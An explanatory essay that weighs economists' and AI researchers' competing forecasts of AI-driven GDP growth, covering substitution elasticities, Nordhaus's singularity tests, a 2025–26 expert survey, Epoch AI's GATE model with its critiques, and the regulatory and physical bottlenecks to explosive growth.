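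Jones takes this as evidence of weak links. The evidence fits a σ below 1 over the whole period, but not during the 1990s, when computers' share rose even as their prices fell. Cloud computing also complicates the data. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Software Eating the World* that when a firm rents computing power through the cloud, statisticians often record a running cost instead of an investment. Part of the income from that computing then appears in the software industry, not in the industries that use it.

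AI's share of spending is still rising. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000% a year. This implies that the price of a given amount of AI output fell by almost 90% a year. GDP measures AI by the amount spent on it, which Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) puts at about $250 billion a year, less than 1% of US output.

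AI could still follow the pattern of computers despite its rising share of GDP. Trammell cites research by the economist James Bessen on several important categories of goods, whose shares of GDP rose as the goods became more abundant, then fell once people had nearly enough of them. AI may be in the first phase.

### New goods after full automation

Baumol's effect is usually an argument about work that machines can't do, but Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that new goods could cause it even under full automation. In his example, machines make everything, and output of an old good doubles every year. People spend only 1/67 of their money on that good and the rest on a newly invented good whose output has stopped growing, so GDP grows by 100%/67, or 1.5% a year. Without the new good, GDP would grow by 100% a year, but people would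 be worse off.

Something similar has already happened with books. As Trammell points out, anyone can open as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

Jess Riedel, replying to Trammell's post, argued that the result comes almost entirely from assumptions about what people want. Riedel saw little reason to expect AI to change the pattern of demand more than earlier advances did. Trammell answered that the technology behind full automation would probably also create products that nobody would otherwise have made. But he would be surprised if this effect alone outweighed the boost from automation. He added that output of new goods could also grow faster than average, which would raise GDP growth.

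By August 2026, Trammell's median forecast was that real GDP growth would peak at about ten times its current rate, close to the threshold for explosive growth. The range around that forecast is very wide. He also gave a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, would permanently keep GDP growth below that level.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching explosion

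Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity, which he defines as economic growth above 20% a year. In his model, growth accelerates without limit if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between information capital (computers, software and similar assets) and other inputs is above 1, because information capital then takes over a growing share of production. In a simulation with σ at 1.25, growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%.

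In his final paper, published in 2021, Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of his six tests and adds other indicators. The table compares his results, which use data ending around 2015, with the tracker's ratings on 1 July 2026.

| Test | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
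| σ between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, could move either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Positive | Mild to strong evidence |
| Productivity growth that official statistics miss | Negative | Dropped, no regular data |

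At the pace Nordhaus measured in his two positive results, capital's share would not reach 80% until about 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level.

Of the tracker's 12 indicators, two show strong evidence of a transformation, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The lab sees no decisive evidence overall. Even the strong ratings may have little to do with AI, because the tracker compares recent data with a forecast that holds each indicator near its 2010 level. An old upward trend can therefore produce a strong rating just by continuing. Capital's share of income had been rising long before the current wave of AI, and Haver Analytics, a data company, finds no AI-driven fall in labour's share up to early 2026.

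These tests could also miss an industrial explosion of the kind Binder describes. In the worked example, machine output doubles every year, but GDP growth drops to 2.4% and the machines' share of spending shrinks. If machines made the machines and people provided the services, capital's share of income would fall too, so Nordhaus's tests for productivity and capital's share would both be negative during the boom.

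Energy use does not depend on GDP weights, so it is a better sign of physical growth than GDP. The tracker rates growth in total energy use as neutral and growth in electricity generation as mild evidence. Another indicator is the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. This share would reach 100% if machines made the product without human labour. It is flat or falling slightly in electronics, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. By these measures, no industrial explosion had begun by mid-2026.

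### When GDP would grow as fast as machines

The worked example assumes that buyers soon have enough machines. But GDP also includes machines that firms buy to expand production and weapons that governments buy. If these purchases remain a constant share of spending, machines keep their weight in GDP regardless of household demand. If machine output doubles every year and everything else grows by 1%, GDP growth exceeds 30% as long as machines account for at least 29% of spending. If machine output doubles every 14 months, the required share is about 36%.

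Private investors might not keep reinvesting that much. In the worked example, an investor who puts everything back into machines owns twice as many after a year, but each machine is worth only a quarter as much human service as before, so the investor can buy about half as many hours of nursing in total. An investor who ultimately wants nursing would do better to sell the machines, while one who wants larger factories has reason to keep reinvesting. Heavy investment would also support the price of machines, so the loss would be smaller than in an economy where only consumers buy them.

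In the early years, GDP growth would probably keep up with physical growth better than the example suggests. Binder expects investors to compete for scarce machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first and give machines a growing share of spending. GDP would fall behind physical output later, once machines were plentiful and cheap.

States may have the strongest reason to keep buying. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival and could spend much of the difference on weapons. A government that feared falling behind would not cut military spending just because drones had become cheap. Some private buyers may be equally hard to satisfy. Riedel expects rapid GDP growth as long as some people want projects with no natural limit, such as exploring other galaxies.

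### Outcomes that follow physical output

A country with ten times as many steelworks and power stations can build ten times as much, even if falling prices keep its GDP growth low. Military strength depends largely on how many weapons a country can build and replace. Binder argues that a small country with an automated industry could field more firepower than a far more populous country without one.

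Material living standards would rise with physical output if the machines make things for people. Housing, food, transport and medical equipment would become more plentiful. But more factories would not produce more of the services that people want from other people. Binder accepts that those services would become expensive relative to manufactured goods. Someone could afford a custom-built mansion but not much more time with a human nurse.

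Neither GDP nor physical output measures how well off people are overall. Trammell and Jones propose a measure based on how much people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, which reflects how much they value the rest of their lives. Economists express this as the value of a statistical life. The growth in lifetime wellbeing is then

growth in the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate.

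For the United States from 1940 to 2024, one version of the calculation gives 6.0% + 1% − 4.7%, or 2.3% a year. Under this calculation, wellbeing rose almost sevenfold, whereas a standard calculation from consumption growth shows it only doubling. An error of one percentage point in any input changes the new measure's result by a full point. The new measure also implies that wellbeing fell by 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024, which is hard to believe.

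## Which disagreements explain the gap between forecasts

Even among forecasters who all measure growth by GDP, some expect about 2.5% a year and others 30% or more. They may disagree about what AI will be able to do, or about how much the economy would grow if AI could do it. Cunningham, who tabulated the fourteen forecasts mentioned at the start, thought they disagreed mainly about what AI will be able to do: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." But a survey with separate questions on the two found more disagreement about the effect on growth.

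### Growth forecasts if AI advances rapidly

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. The survey collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. Participants took eight hours on average to answer the questions.

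Respondents forecast US growth first without assuming a scenario, then under each of three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes with occasional help. In the moderate scenario, robots can load one in any American home as fast as most people can. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most mental and physical work. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

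The economists' median forecast was US growth of 2.5% a year, both for 2025–2029 and for 2045–2049. If AI progress was rapid, they expected 3.3% in the earlier period and 3.5% in the later one. An extra point of growth a year would make the US economy about 25% larger by 2050. Explosive growth, which is defined for world output, is more than 27 points above 2.5%, so even if the economists had been certain of rapid progress, their forecast would have been only about one point closer to it.

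AI experts expected faster growth. Their median growth forecast for 2045–2049 rose from 3.0% to 5.3% in the rapid scenario, and a quarter of them forecast 10% or more. The forecasts for 2025–2029 are little evidence about the effect of capable robots, because that period ends almost a year before the date the scenarios describe.

### Why "most tasks" is not full automation

In the rapid scenario, robots can "navigate an arbitrary home anywhere in the world", make a hot drink, wash up and "fix any plumbing issues that arise while they're doing the dishes". They are faster and more reliable than most people and need no guidance. In advanced factories, robots work without human help even on the jobs that demand the most skilful hands, coordination and judgement.

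This description is demanding, but it leaves out mines, building sites and power lines. It also requires only that such robots exist. The survey caps the cost of computation at a human professional's pay but sets no limit on the price of the robot. By Denain and Rivière's estimates, the humanoids built by the end of 2030 could do little more than 1% of the world's manual work.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes AI that surpasses people at "many cognitive and physical tasks" in its abstract, but at "most" in its main text. Neither means full automation, which could raise output far more. If "most" means 70% of tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, and output of the automated tasks becomes practically unlimited, the weak-link formula gives a 1.7-fold rise in total output if displaced workers stay idle and a 5.6-fold rise if they all move to the remaining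 tasks. Spread over 20 years, these gains would add about 2.6% and 9% a year, respectively. If machines could also do the last 30% of tasks, there would be no such ceiling.

An economist could therefore accept the rapid scenario in full, expect people to keep the other 30% of tasks, and reasonably forecast growth of 3 to 5%. A shortage of robots is a weaker reason to forecast low growth in 2045, because robots could match the world's manual workforce well before then if their production doubled every year after 2030. Economists who expect 3.5% growth in the late 2040s must think that robot production will grow much more slowly, that people will keep essential tasks, or that something other than labour will hold growth back.

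### Whether economists disagree about AI or its effects

Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress explained much more of the gap between the economists' forecasts than disagreement about how likely rapid progress was. The researchers attributed about 16% of the total variance in growth forecasts for 2025–2029 to the first disagreement and only 0.3% to the second. The rest, about 84%, came from each economist's own uncertainty. The shares for 2045–2049 were similar, at 19%, 0.3% and 80%.

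This ratio depends heavily on how much growth the respondents think AI would cause. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability below 7%, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress added one percentage point to growth, a 13-point difference in probability would change the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. If it raised growth to 30%, the same difference would change the forecast by about 3.6 points.

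A hypothetical example in the survey illustrates the same point. Two forecasters expect growth of 6% or 8% after rapid AI progress and about 2% otherwise, but one puts the probability of rapid progress at 10% and the other at 40%. Their disagreement about that probability explains 11% of the variance, while their disagreement about the effects of AI explains only 3%. Cunningham may therefore be right about people who expect highly capable AI to transform growth, though most of the surveyed economists do not.

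The method also understates disagreement about AI. The researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so a dispute over which of those two is more likely counts as a dispute about effects. They also capped growth at 10% to stop extreme forecasts from dominating the variance, so a forecast of 30% counts the same as one of 10%.

Respondents may also have imagined different technology when forecasting for the same scenario. The researchers think this mattered little, because the written answers were broadly consistent. But respondents who departed from the scenario most often imagined faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics than it described. Some forecasts for "rapid" progress may therefore apply to an economy where physical work is still a bottleneck.

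Another group of experts answered a shorter version of the questions in February 2026. The economists in this group gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice that of the main sample, but forecast the same 2.5% growth for 2025–2029. For 2045–2049 they forecast 3.0%, compared with 2.5% in the main sample. The groups contained different people, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the finding that economists can become more optimistic about AI without expecting much more growth.

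### The reasons economists gave

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity. Others expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars or political instability to offset some of the gains.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that some economists also thought physical bottlenecks would limit growth, citing energy, chips and the time it takes to build data centres. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one wrote about the years to 2030. This is a good reason to expect little change by 2030, but a much weaker one for 2050, since most power plants and factories take far less than 20 years to build.

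Several economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it. But Erdil and Besiroglu point out that no past economy could replace nearly all its workers with machines. The researchers also suspect that respondents relied too much on past growth because the survey displayed it prominently next to the questions.

Respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs. Some added that US GDP might stop being a useful measure, for instance if economic activity expanded into space. The survey did not measure how much each reason changed a forecast, so it cannot show what share of the economists' caution comes from physical bottlenecks.

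### How GATE gets from computing power to growth

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and growth, produces much higher growth forecasts. In the model, spending on chips, data centres and research increases effective compute, which is the amount of computation available, adjusted for better algorithms. Some of this compute is used to train AI to do more tasks, and the rest to run AI as digital workers on tasks it can already do. Output rises, and part of the gain pays for more computing. Epoch AI calls this cycle an automation feedback loop.

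The share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with each tenfold increase in the effective compute used for training:

share = starting share + (1 − starting share) × tenfold increases so far / tenfold increases needed.

Suppose machines start with 10% of tasks and full automation requires nine tenfold increases. Each tenfold increase then automates another 10% of tasks.

The GATE model treats manual and mental tasks alike, so enough computation automates plumbing as well as accounting. Users can make full automation require more computation, but cannot specify that robots arrive late or cost too much. The model does include other physical limits. New capital becomes more expensive if the economy installs it quickly, energy and waste heat limit the amount of computing, and users can add an input in fixed supply, such as land.

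Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the GATE model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks. They had not expected such fast growth so long before full automation. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of about 0.61, twice the value that Jones and Tonetti use.

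These growth rates depend on how many tasks the economy automates and how quickly. At a σ of 0.61, automating 30% of tasks can raise output roughly 2.5-fold if workers move freely, which is enough for about five years of growth at 20%. Growth continues at that pace only if AI keeps taking over more tasks. In GATE, heavy investment makes this possible. The model's best plan for 2025 was to spend $25 trillion on AI, almost a quarter of world output. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together invested about $450 billion that year, less than a fiftieth of that amount.

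Potlogea and Ho modeled three changes that slow growth: developers keep only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure whether AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never find other work. With all three changes, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation. The first two changes lower initial AI investment only to about 15% of world output, which is still far more than current spending.

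Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain why actual investment was so much lower than in GATE. They suggest that investors may expect regulation or high taxes, or may doubt that robots can do physical work cheaply. If robots are expensive, that is a physical bottleneck that GATE leaves out, and the gap in investment could be evidence for it. But the gap could equally come from caution or from competition that keeps profits low.

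GATE's default settings produce world growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. They treat the model as a source of broad lessons, and they think it is hard to defend near-certainty that explosive growth will or won't happen this century. The model may be too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves out productivity growth from research outside AI.

### Economists' objections to GATE

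In the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of such fast growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that a world average this high would require similar gains from people who mine ore by hand or do low-paid cleaning work. Fradkin expected housing and medical research to hold growth back.

Their criticism of the model's structure matters more because it also applies to later years. They argued that Epoch AI had little evidence for the shape of the automation curve or for the assumption that machines already do 10% of tasks. They also objected to using one elasticity for every pair of tasks, which implies that trimming a hedge substitutes for driving a bus as easily as any other job does. Jones and Tonetti's model also uses one elasticity, so this objection is a reason to distrust precise results from either side.

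Benzell and Fradkin also used their own podcast as an example. AI now writes the transcript, but without AI they would probably not have published one, so automating the task saved them almost no labour. A model that counts every automated task as replacing a worker would overstate the gain.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, called it an impressive achievement but questioned its fixed value for substitution. An AI that now helps experienced staff might later supervise or replace them, so σ could change during the transition. He also noted that a single planner makes all the model's investment decisions, and that automation never creates new tasks for people, such as taking part in trials of AI-designed drugs. AI could make these trials a worse bottleneck by producing so many promising drugs that there aren't enough patients to test them.

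### Changing one assumption at a time

No published model contains all the disputed mechanisms, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap between 2.5% and 30% each one explains. Each row of the table shows how a model's result changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. The rows use different models and starting points, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. Some numbers are published figures converted into yearly growth or doubling times.

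| Assumption | Model and setting | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ between tasks | Jones and Tonetti's formula, with AI doing 95% of tasks and workers staying put | From 0.3 to 0.5 | Average growth over 20 years rises from 6.6% to 16% a year |
| Tasks never automated | Jones and Tonetti's simulation at the historical pace | From none to 3% | Little change for 75 years, after which growth falls to 0.5% instead of exploding |
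| Robot arrival | Denain and Rivière's production scenario | From 2027 to 2032 | The surge in robot production comes about five years later |
| Robot and computing cost | Binder's tables at present running hours, before delays and consumption | Ten times higher | Doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years |
| Construction delay | Binder's formula, with everything reinvested | From half a year to two years on average | Doubling time rises from 1.2 to 1.8 years |
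| Saving | Binder's tables, with plants stopping only for maintenance | From reinvesting everything to the saving rate Binder predicts | Doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.2 years |
| Automation of experiments | Benjamin Jones's research model, with half of equipment and materials still needed | From half of human research tasks to all of them | Research becomes 36 times as fast instead of 4 times |

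The rows based on Binder's work all assume full automation. Growth counts as explosive if the economy doubles in less than about 2.6 years. None of the three changes prevents explosive growth alone, but together they can. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, new capital takes two years to enter service and the economy reinvests half its output, growth is about 14% a year by a rough calculation. That would still be more than five times the economists' median forecast.

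The saving rate can matter even more. If plants stop for maintenance, full automation at today's saving rate raises growth to only about 8% a year, and reaching 30% requires more investment.

The elasticity of substitution (σ) between machine and human work matters only while people still do essential tasks, so forecasters who disagree about σ are partly disagreeing about how long automation will stay incomplete.

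The row on tasks that people keep forever implies that data may not settle the dispute soon. At the historical pace, several more decades of steady growth would be little evidence about whether growth will eventually explode, though at the computer industry's pace the difference would appear within decades.

Automating experiments greatly speeds up research, but it raises growth permanently only if better technology keeps expanding the research effort, as it does in Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation.

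### Regulation as a limit that is not physical

Regulation could hold back growth even if labour, energy and materials were plentiful. *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a blog post about GATE, objects that the model leaves out regulatory, legal and social obstacles, which may largely determine what happens if AI does not take off quickly. Survey respondents were told that regulation could delay the use of AI, so their forecasts for rapid progress probably include some of this delay.

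Some rules only slow construction. Binder's formula for building delays gives a rough estimate of their effect. Suppose an automated economy reinvests everything and could grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 per year without delays. If new capital takes half a year to enter service, the economy grows about 80% a year. If permits add two years to that delay, growth falls to about 41%. If they add five years, it falls to about 26%, below the explosive threshold. Environmental reviews and grid connections can take years today, so ordinary rules could slow growth substantially if governments did not speed up these processes.

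A law can reserve a task for people even when machines could do it perfectly, for example by requiring hospitals to employ human nurses or courts to have human judges. The task then limits output in the same way as one that machines cannot do, except that a government can remove the limit by changing the law.

Physical and legal limits are often hard to separate. Housing, one of Fradkin's examples, needs materials and labour but also permission to build. New drugs take a long time to reach patients because diseases develop slowly and because regulators require trials. A forecaster cannot tell from slow growth alone which kind of limit matters more in these industries.

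Rules also differ between countries. If one large country allowed automated factories and others did not, its share of world output would rise until its growth largely determined the world's. Regulation would therefore limit world growth in the long run only if most large economies restricted automation, or if those that did could keep the necessary chips and minerals from the rest. Erdil and Besiroglu judged it unlikely that regulation would block explosive growth, but the outcome depends on politics as much as economics.

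The median forecast among economists in the survey was that a tax of $50 per megawatt-hour on heavy electricity use by AI would leave GDP growth in 2030 unchanged, even with rapid progress. This is what one would expect from people who think AI will add little to growth by then, and it does not cover stricter rules.

### What the evidence up to late 2026 can show

AI had added little to measured output by late 2026. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The figure is small partly because most of the spending is on imported equipment. Including the effect of the stock market boom raises the estimate to about 0.6%. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

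These figures show that AI had not yet transformed the US economy, but they are a poor test of physical bottlenecks. Even with a σ of 0.3, doubling the output of all cognitive work would raise GDP by 14%. The measured effect is so far below this that the economy cannot yet have come close to the limit that weak links impose. Slow adoption could explain the small gain just as well as bottlenecks could. The data-centre figure also measures spending on AI rather than how much AI produces.

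Most forecasts of AI's abilities have been too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts made over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was a bold forecast at the time. AI reached 94% by September.

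This record is a good reason to raise the 14% probability that economists gave to rapid progress, at least for mental work. It is much weaker evidence about robots, because solving a mathematics problem requires no contact with the physical world. It also doesn't test the economists' views on growth, since they could badly underestimate AI progress and still be right that better AI would add only one percentage point to growth.

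Todd also compared revenue forecasts with actual revenue, which is more relevant to economic growth. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. That is still well under 1% of US GDP, and sales can grow quickly without any increase in what factories or building sites produce.

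Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, still expects full automation to take a long time. In a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, he gave a median estimate of 2040 and about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His median is much later than the dates at which GATE's default settings produce explosive growth, but earlier than the late 2040s, when the surveyed economists expect growth of 3.5% even after rapid progress.

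If Erdil's date for full automation is right, growth could be slow throughout the 2030s and explosive afterwards. But the date is one person's judgement, and it combines the time needed for better AI, capable robots, new factories and permission to use them. Readers cannot tell from it how much of the wait he attributes to physical bottlenecks.
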